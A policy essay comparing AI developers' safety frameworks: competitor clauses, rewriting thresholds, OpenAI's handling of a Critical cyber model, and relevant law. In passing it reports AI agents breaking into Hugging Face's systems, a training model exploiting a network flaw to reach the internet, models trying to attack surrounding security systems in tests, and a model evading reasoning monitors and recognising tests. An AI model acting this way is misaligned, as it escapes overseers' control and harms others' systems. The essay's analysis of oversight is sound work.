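OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added one as section 4.3, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

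- it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened;
- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. If the evidence about a competitor is inconclusive, OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not apply.

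The second condition is the most important and the least precise. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase in the risk. Even a 0.2 percentage point increase in the probability of an event that would kill 10,000 people adds 20 expected deaths.

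The fourth condition sets a minimum that depends on how strong the competitor's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon and the competitor's stopped 40, OpenAI would satisfy this condition by stopping 41. Successful attempts on its own model would rise from 1 to 59 per 100, and only the vaguer second condition could prevent that.

The table below compares section 4.3 with Anthropic's nearest equivalent on the eight parts of an exception clause. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is smaller, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If this reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no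 financial stake in the company, must both approve.

| Part | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, version 3.4, marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Partial: a confirmed competitor, and no "meaningful" added risk | Open: high risk across the industry, of which Anthropic adds relatively little |
| Approver | Internal: the chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Stronger: the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer, plus the board and the trust |
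| Size | Partial: safeguards must stay above the competitor's | None |
| Duration | None | Partial: a new risk report every three to six months |
| Cost | None beyond disclosure | None beyond disclosure |
| Record | Present: public acknowledgment and supporting information | Present: a published report, with redactions |
| Return path | None | None |
| Sanction | None stated | None stated |

Neither clause is bounded. OpenAI's has better grounds for an exception and some limit on its size, while Anthropic's has a better approver and a regular review. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, but the officer responsible for the policy makes judgment calls about how to interpret it, so that officer could decide whether the trust has a vote.

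The lack of a rule for restoring safeguards matters because competitors change. Suppose OpenAI lowered a safeguard in March because of a competitor's model, and the competitor fixed its own safeguards in May. A sensible company might check again and restore what it removed, but Section 4.3 doesn't require either step or set a date for it.

#### The other route, through section 4.2

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The group considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

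Section 4.2 attaches none of the four conditions to this factor. Suppose the group would normally reject a safeguard that stops 90 percent of attacks, but accepts it because a competitor's model stops only 50 percent. The group has found the safeguard sufficient, so OpenAI has not "adjusted" a requirement and does not have to announce an adjustment. "Any public evidence" is also a much lower standard than rigorous confirmation.

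The two sections overlap, and a company under pressure would have good reason to prefer the one with fewer conditions. OpenAI might intend section 4.3 to govern every case where a competitor's weakness lowers the standard, which would be the safer reading. It also promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, so outsiders might still learn that the baseline had made a difference. OpenAI could fix the overlap by adding a sentence that applies section 4.3's conditions whenever baseline risk changes the group's answer.

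### Comparisons built into the threshold

Other developers make the comparison earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. Williams and colleagues collected the wording in force in October 2025.

Meta went furthest, counting a model as meeting its critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally capable models and either would be enough for an attacker, removing one would still leave the attacker the other. Read literally, the definition then covers neither model, even though the attack could not happen without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

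Microsoft considered the "marginal capability uplift" that a model gave beyond available tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in September 2025 but kept a narrower exception, under which it might lower the recommended level of security against model theft if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

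Comparisons with openly downloadable models are the most defensible kind. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. The competitor can't recall the copies, so the reason for the exception will not soon disappear. Google can also test the open model itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept comparisons with open models for security, according to Williams and colleagues, but is less clear about other safety measures.

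Like the acquisitions that Regulation XX excludes by definition, a comparison inside the threshold leaves no exception for anyone to record.

### Three things a developer would have to know

The reasoning behind these clauses has three premises: another developer's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that developer lacks equivalent safeguards, and lowering one's own safeguards would therefore add no meaningful risk beyond what the world already faces. Williams and colleagues treat each premise as a step that a company would have to verify, and they find serious problems with all three.

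A company can easily overestimate a competitor's model, because it may have to rely on press releases and test results that exaggerate performance or can't be compared with its own results. Even a company's own models, to which it has full access, are hard to classify. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections before it had established whether the model needed them, explaining that evaluations were "inherently challenging".

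A company can also underestimate a competitor's safeguards. Developers keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. A company may overlook safeguards that give similar protection to its own but use different methods. These mistakes tend to make the competitor look careless, and a company that wants to lower its own safeguards has little reason to check for them.

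If a company is 80 percent sure of each of the three premises and its possible errors are independent, there is only a 51 percent chance that all three are true, which few people would call rigorous confirmation.

#### When a second weak model adds risk

The third premise depends on what kind of harm the safeguard prevents. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk to stay the same, even if the two models are equally capable:

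| Condition | What it requires | Williams and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Malicious users know about the competitor's weakly protected model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it easily | Questionable |
| No complementarity | Using both models together gives them no extra help | Unlikely |

Suppose 100 people want help making a weapon. Forty know about the competitor's weakly safeguarded model and can use it. The other 60 try a better-known model, whose safeguards stop them. If the better-known developer lowers its safeguards to match, up to 100 people get help instead of 40. The change would give no additional people help if all 100 had already been using the competitor's model, but a developer can't assume that. An open model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a popular chatbot requires only an account.

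Complementarity between models is harder to rule out. One model may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the software, so someone can do more with both than with either alone. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

Accidents don't work like this, because a person harmed by one model had no plan to find another. Williams and colleagues mention bad medical advice and harm to users' mental health, where the damage grows with the number of users. Suppose a competitor's model has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million, while a more careful developer's model has 100 million users and harms 1 in every million. Each model harms 100 people. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its model harms 9 in every million, that model is still safer per user than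 the competitor's, but the total number of people harmed rises from 200 to 1,000. The example is only an analogy for these frameworks, since OpenAI's covers much larger harms, but it shows that staying "more protective" than a competitor does not keep the total risk down.

For loss of control, where a model escapes human oversight, a second weak model may simply double the danger. If two models each carry a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is:

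1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent

Ten such models would bring the chance to 9.6 percent. The second developer can truthfully say it added less than one percentage point, but it nearly doubled the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest the true risk could be higher, because escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code. It could also be lower than the formula gives if both models would fail for the same reason in the same circumstances. But no developer knows enough about such events to assume its own model adds nothing.

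Competitor clauses are therefore most plausible for misuse of a capability that attackers can already get easily elsewhere, and least plausible for loss of control. Section 4.3 limits each adjustment to one area of capability, but its conditions are the same whether the danger comes from a malicious user or from the model itself.

### How small downgrades accumulate

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one defector causes many others to lower their safeguards at once. In the "boiling frog" version, companies make small reductions one after another, and nobody notices the total.

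OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would help, but not enough. Suppose five careful developers each run a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe per year, and a sixth releases a model with a 1 percent risk. If the risks are independent, the total is about 1.5 percent. One careful developer then relaxes its safeguards until its risk is 0.95 percent, just below the sixth developer's. The next goes to 0.9 percent, and the others to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 percent.

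Each developer has stayed safer than all those that relaxed before it and has added less than one percentage point, but the total risk has risen from 1.5 to 5.1 percent. A regulator who reviewed the five decisions one by one might find each reasonable, as the approver in the boom year did with the seven requests, and approve them all.

This example assumes that everyone measures accurately. If companies underestimate each other's safeguards, the standard can fall. Suppose the first company's safeguards stop 90 percent of attacks, but the second believes they stop only 85 percent and sets its own at 87. The third underestimates the second by the same five points and sets its own at 84. After five companies have done this, the last one's safeguards stop 75 percent, although each believes it has improved on its predecessor by two percentage points.

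A fixed baseline would stop this kind of ratchet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already use them elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's new release cannot change either baseline. The companies could also measure the effect of lowering a safeguard against a fixed baseline, although such a baseline becomes less realistic as dangerous capabilities spread.

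Other industries also use relative standards. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This tends to keep standards up because it compares new systems with good current practice. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

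They also compare AI developers to owners of asbestos mines. In their example, someone has worked at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that protecting the worker at its own mine would have changed nothing, since the other four owners provided no protection. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable anyway. A developer that had recognized a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it because of a competitor would find it especially hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

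### The developers' case

The collective action argument is still serious. A developer that holds back alone bears all the losses, while the reduction in risk may be small and temporary. Customers, researchers and investors can move to a company that takes fewer precautions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for remarking that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is self-serving but could be true.

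Whether a pause reduces risk depends on how less careful developers respond. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 2 percent chance, for a total of about 2.5 percent. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one may gain money and talent that raise its own risk. The world would still be safer if that risk rose to 2.2 percent, but less safe if it rose to 2.8 percent. Nobody can currently estimate the size of that increase with much confidence.

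The same figures give far less support to removing safeguards. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its own risk reaches 1.9 percent, the combined risk rises to about 3.9 percent. To offset this, the careful developer's stronger market position would have to cut the careless developer's risk from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent, which seems a lot to expect. The argument is therefore a better case for continuing with existing safeguards while others race ahead than for weakening them. In that respect, version 3.4 is more defensible than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it keeps a set of protections in place whatever competitors do.

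Strict safeguards can also bring commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues point out that a company known for safety may attract customers and staff, suffer less damage to its reputation and have more influence on future regulation. If these benefits are large, a company loses less by keeping strict safeguards than is assumed in the collective action argument.

Calvin also objected that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded to his criticisms by listing costly steps the company had taken, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. These examples suggest that a developer may hold back without a binding promise. But a promise is most useful when keeping it is expensive, and competitors, regulators and the public can't plan around restraint the company is free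 to abandon.

Governments could remove much of the problem by requiring the same safeguards from every developer, as Anthropic recommends. Until they do, a developer with a competitor clause has mixed incentives. It may lobby for such rules, and Anthropic must report its efforts to do so whenever it relies on marginal risk. But the clause also means the developer has less to lose without those rules.

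### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. According to Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others move ahead with weak safeguards "has not yet arisen". The lack of announcements is weak evidence that competitors' conduct has made no difference, because only some of these frameworks would require one. OpenAI could take a competitor into account under section 4.2, or Meta could decide that a model was not unique, without having to announce it.

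Anthropic's commitments may soon face a test. In November 2026 the company amended its filing for a stock market listing to state that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this determination on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic has to judge how close its competitors are and how good their safeguards are. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The summary doesn't specify which part, so it is not evidence that the company had relied on a competitor's weakness.

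Later that month, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

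Anthropic did not need a commitment to do this, since it had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The delay suggests that a leading developer can hold back for six weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It is much weaker evidence about a delay of a year. Anthropic could lose its lead in that time, which would end its duty to wait under the first commitment in its appendix.

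## Rewriting or reinterpreting a threshold once it is reached

A developer that can change the rule doesn't need an exception, or a careless competitor to justify one. Anthropic openly changed its rule in February 2026, when it replaced its pledge to pause.

Suppose a bank with $100 million of capital has lent $28 million to one firm, above its limit of 25 percent of capital. Its directors could raise the limit to 30 percent. They could exclude the $5 million of the loan that a government guarantees, which would leave $23 million subject to the limit. Or they could leave the limit and its scope unchanged but count a plan to reduce the loan as compliance. The firm would still owe the bank $28 million in every case. JPMorgan got a similar result in 2012 by adopting a new risk model that halved its measured risk.

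AI developers have the most room to reinterpret the duty. A typical framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce a risk, so a developer can change what the framework requires without rewriting it, by changing its view of what is sufficient.

### Telling learning from evasion

Some changes to thresholds are necessary because developers wrote the first ones before any model came close to reaching them, and they need to be able to correct their mistakes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features that developers' frameworks share. Outsiders therefore need a way to distinguish changes based on new knowledge from changes meant to avoid a duty. They can look at when the developer made the change, whether it loosened the rule, whether the developer gave its reasons beforehand, and whether anyone outside the company reviewed it.

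Loosening a threshold shortly before a model reaches it is evidence of evasion, but this evidence is easy to overrate. Suppose developers make 100 amendments that loosen thresholds, each within the two years before a model reaches the threshold. Eighty reflect honest learning and are spread evenly over the two years, while 20 are evasive and all come in the last two months. About seven of the honest amendments also fall in those two months, so roughly three-quarters of the late amendments are evasive. But developers learn most about a threshold when they test models close to it, so honest amendments may also cluster late. If half of them came in the last two months, only a third of the late amendments would be evasive.

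A revision may tighten some rules and loosen others, so its overall direction can be hard to judge. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave AI self-improvement its own category and introduced formal reports on safeguards. It also dropped persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, gave safety drills a lower priority and added the competitor clause. There is no obvious way to add up these changes, so it is easier to compare what the old and new texts would require for the next model the developer plans to release.

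A reason for changing a threshold is more credible if the developer gave it before seeing the test results. For example, a developer could announce in January that it will raise a threshold if a study of novices finds that models at the current level give them no real help. If it raises the threshold in June after such a study, outsiders can check its reason against the announcement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 revision, described the framework as a living document that the company would keep updating as it learned more, but did not specify what evidence would lead to a change.

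Outside review helps most when the reviewer can see the old rule, the new rule and the evidence, and can publish an objection. OpenAI changes its framework through the same internal procedure it uses to approve safeguards, so the chief executive or a delegate decides unless the board steps in. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group.

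### OpenAI's promise to halt

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human guidance. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without human guidance.

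When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need during development. The appendix describes safeguards and security controls for the High level only. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified standards for both at that level. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical.

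OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to continue developing a model only if it scored the remaining risk, after safeguards, as High or lower. The 2025 version still requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but its halt on development ends once OpenAI has specified a standard. OpenAI does not have to publish that standard or show it to anyone outside the company.

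### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

The promise came due in August 2026 because of a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework; its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads are still on hold |
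| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins releasing Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes a new account of how it manages risk |

OpenAI reached its August conclusion the night before announcing it, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework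 required, although the framework used the word "halt" rather than "slow".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

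That two-week pause is weak evidence that the Critical threshold restrained the company. OpenAI later explained that the pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI would probably have paused that training even if the framework had never mentioned Critical models. The restrictions on Astra from August 7 are better evidence because OpenAI imposed them in response to the threshold.

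#### Has OpenAI revised the framework?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18, 2026, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but the company apparently had not published a revised version by the end of November. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

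OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group is responsible for assessing the safeguards for every deployment the framework covers. The difference may be just loose wording in a blog post, but it shows why a revised framework matters, because outsiders cannot be sure which practice binds the company while the old text stands and newer posts describe a different one.

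Astra therefore became Critical before OpenAI made the update it had expected to make first. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had called this an expectation rather than a commitment. But the update would have let people examine the standard for Critical models before any such model existed.

### Did OpenAI meet its own condition?

The answer depends on when the duty to halt began, what it covered and what ended it.

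If the duty began only when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, the company may never have had to halt, because it had new standards by then. If it began on August 7 and lasted until OpenAI restarted the large run, it could have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra for three weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the company's legal duties, supports the earlier date. In it, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

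#### The case that OpenAI met it

The framework required OpenAI to specify standards, and OpenAI specified some. Its August 18 monitoring requirements are precise enough to test. Automated systems monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of such a case surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

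Stopping all Astra work could also have delayed the safeguards. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved workloads to the more secure environments, and that research needed access to the model. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that no workload could proceed until it met the requirements, however long that took.

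OpenAI also published test results before the release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did.

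#### The case that OpenAI released itself

OpenAI wrote the duty, measured the model, set the standard, judged that the safeguards met it, and stood to earn money from the release. No outsider had to agree at any point. On August 7 the company promised to work with government agencies and safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities, but this gave them no say in whether the safeguards were good enough.

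The published results are hard to judge because *Path to Astra* does not give the scores that OpenAI required. The 2025 framework calls for an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. If OpenAI had announced in July that a Critical model must refuse at least 90 percent of such requests, a result of 91.5 percent would show that Astra had passed. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra met the standard or OpenAI set it after seeing the results.

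A refusal rate of 91.5 percent also does not establish by itself that the risk is acceptable, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each of ten attempts has an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The actual chance could be much lower because OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that blocks harmful requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure.

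In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) described a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the first Critical finding, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

#### Which reading fits better

OpenAI's conduct fits the wording of its promise better than the purpose. Having "specified" a standard is an easy requirement to meet, and OpenAI probably met it. The company also accepted real delays and tightened its earlier practice, which would be surprising if it had only wanted to get around the threshold. But the halt was presumably meant to keep OpenAI from deciding under pressure what a Critical model required. Instead, OpenAI wrote the requirements while it had a Critical model waiting, and the public had two days between the designation and the release to examine its reasons.

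An incident then tested the new requirements. OpenAI had written on August 18 that it was designing its network controls so that no single compromise could give a model unauthorized internet access. On September 20, a research model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November account, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

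This was 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. It suggests that a company can specify a control without having one that works, and that a halt should continue until someone has tested the controls. However, the 11-day stop was broader than anything OpenAI did in August over the Critical threshold itself.

### Does the threshold still bind?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the November account cites as a case in which the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. This decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's limits still restrain it, because a developer that always adjusted its standards to fit the next model would have had no reason to hold one back.

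But OpenAI has not published a complete standard for Critical models, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a fixed requirement or the company's leaders were uncomfortable with it. Either is a good reason to delay a release, but only a fixed requirement would let people predict what will happen next time.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, on November 17. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's findings that both models are Critical for cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

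GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than the first Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Both findings weaken the kind of evidence OpenAI relied on in September. If a model can tell a test from real use, it is less reassuring that it didn't attack a security system in a test. A standard set by OpenAI in advance might have required monitors to catch a certain share of attempted sabotage, and outsiders could then have compared the new model with the old one. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unfavorable results, but without such a standard it is hard to know what result would have stopped the release.

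The next dispute over wording will probably be about the self-improvement category, where the 2025 framework has the same kind of halt for a model that reaches Critical. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months, so OpenAI could recognize this only after months of very rapid progress. The alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could be met earlier but is more open to argument. OpenAI could make it less so by specifying the safeguards before it has a model that needs them.

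### Outside assessors arrive after the release

On November 16, about ten weeks after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organizations to assess its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

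The terms give the assessors some independence. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish a finding based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

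According to the article, the assessments are welcome but fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The four assessors will study models, training and safeguards, but none of their announced tasks includes reviewing changes to the Preparedness Framework, such as a rewritten threshold. Their reports could still make such changes easier to judge. For instance, if METR found that monitoring missed a certain kind of behavior, OpenAI would find it harder to justify a revision that relied more on monitoring.

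### A limit designed to move

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a limit that would change by design. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop. Each time a model was about to pass a set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

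Announcing in advance that a limit will rise with better evidence is more honest than deciding to raise it once a model reaches it. Shared limits would also ease the competitive pressure that leads developers to write competitor clauses. But "confidence" is not a testable ground for raising a limit unless someone specifies whose confidence counts and what evidence it requires. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

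The proposed measure also lets developers change their results without changing what a model can do. OpenAI favors basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A cap on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity.

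Suppose the minimum perplexity is 12, and a model has a perplexity of 10 on a text that it divides into 1,000 tokens. The model is over the capability limit. If its developer used longer tokens and divided the same text into 800, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a perplexity of 10^(1,000/800), or about 17.8, and would comply. Regulators who anticipated this could prevent it by measuring prediction per character of text instead of per token.

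OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable through later training, and the other evaluations would have to detect those gains. Pachocki also acknowledges that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

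### What the law requires when a framework changes

Developers in California and the European Union already have some legal duties when they change a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

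| | California, Senate Bill 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | Publish the new text within 30 days after a material change | Give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it |
| Justification | Published with the new text | A changelog that explains how and why the framework changed |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year, and sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
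| Outside audit of the change | None | None, though outside evaluators must test many models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
| Constraint on content | Topics the framework must cover, but no required thresholds | Measurable risk tiers and a framework that is at least state of the art |

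New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is modeled closely on California's law. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

#### Breaking a promise and withdrawing it

California law allows the state to fine a developer that doesn't follow its published framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one. A developer that expects to break its own rule can therefore avoid a violation by amending the rule first. The law may even encourage this, because before it existed, a developer that ignored an inconvenient promise risked only its reputation.

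The 30 days also run from the date of the change, so if OpenAI had amended its legal framework on August 7, it could have waited until September 6 to publish the new text, three days after it began releasing Astra. Publication would still have helped people judge what the company had done, but it would have come too late for them to influence the release.

A $1 million penalty is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which earns that much in less than half an hour. Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which might well exceed the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early.

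#### Which document is binding

These duties apply to the framework that a developer uses to comply with the law. OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026, as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In a post announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements.

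The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. Its highest cyber capability tier, Tier 3, has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

However, the Frontier Governance Framework does not include the promise to halt development. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. If OpenAI deleted the promise to halt from the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not changed its legal framework and so had no duty under Senate Bill 53 to publish a justification. California could still act if the company made materially false or misleading statements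 about its risks, but that would be harder to prove.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He publicly criticized those incidents and the company's culture, but not its plan to rewrite the framework.

#### Where European rules constrain the content

The EU Code goes further than California's law because it restricts what a revised framework may contain. In the Frontier Governance Framework, for example, the highest cyber tier is Tier 3, whose description Astra appears to meet. If it does, OpenAI would have to add a higher tier, because the Code requires one that the model has not reached. This requirement is useful because the company would have to describe the next danger before building a model that poses it.

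The requirement that a framework be at least state of the art should also make it harder to remove a safeguard that other developers still use. But the state of the art depends on what leading developers do, so if several of them dropped their promises to halt development, a framework without such a promise could still qualify.

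## A bounded exception clause for AI thresholds, worked through

Neither OpenAI's competitor clause nor Anthropic's has a return path or a sanction. A drafter could add both by borrowing from the rules for bank exposures, aircraft repairs and methyl bromide.

Suppose the underlying rule concerns cybersecurity. Once a model passes a stated capability threshold, its developer may not deploy it unless every safeguard on a list is working, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack software. Deploying the model means giving access to anyone outside the isolated team that tests it.

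### The clause

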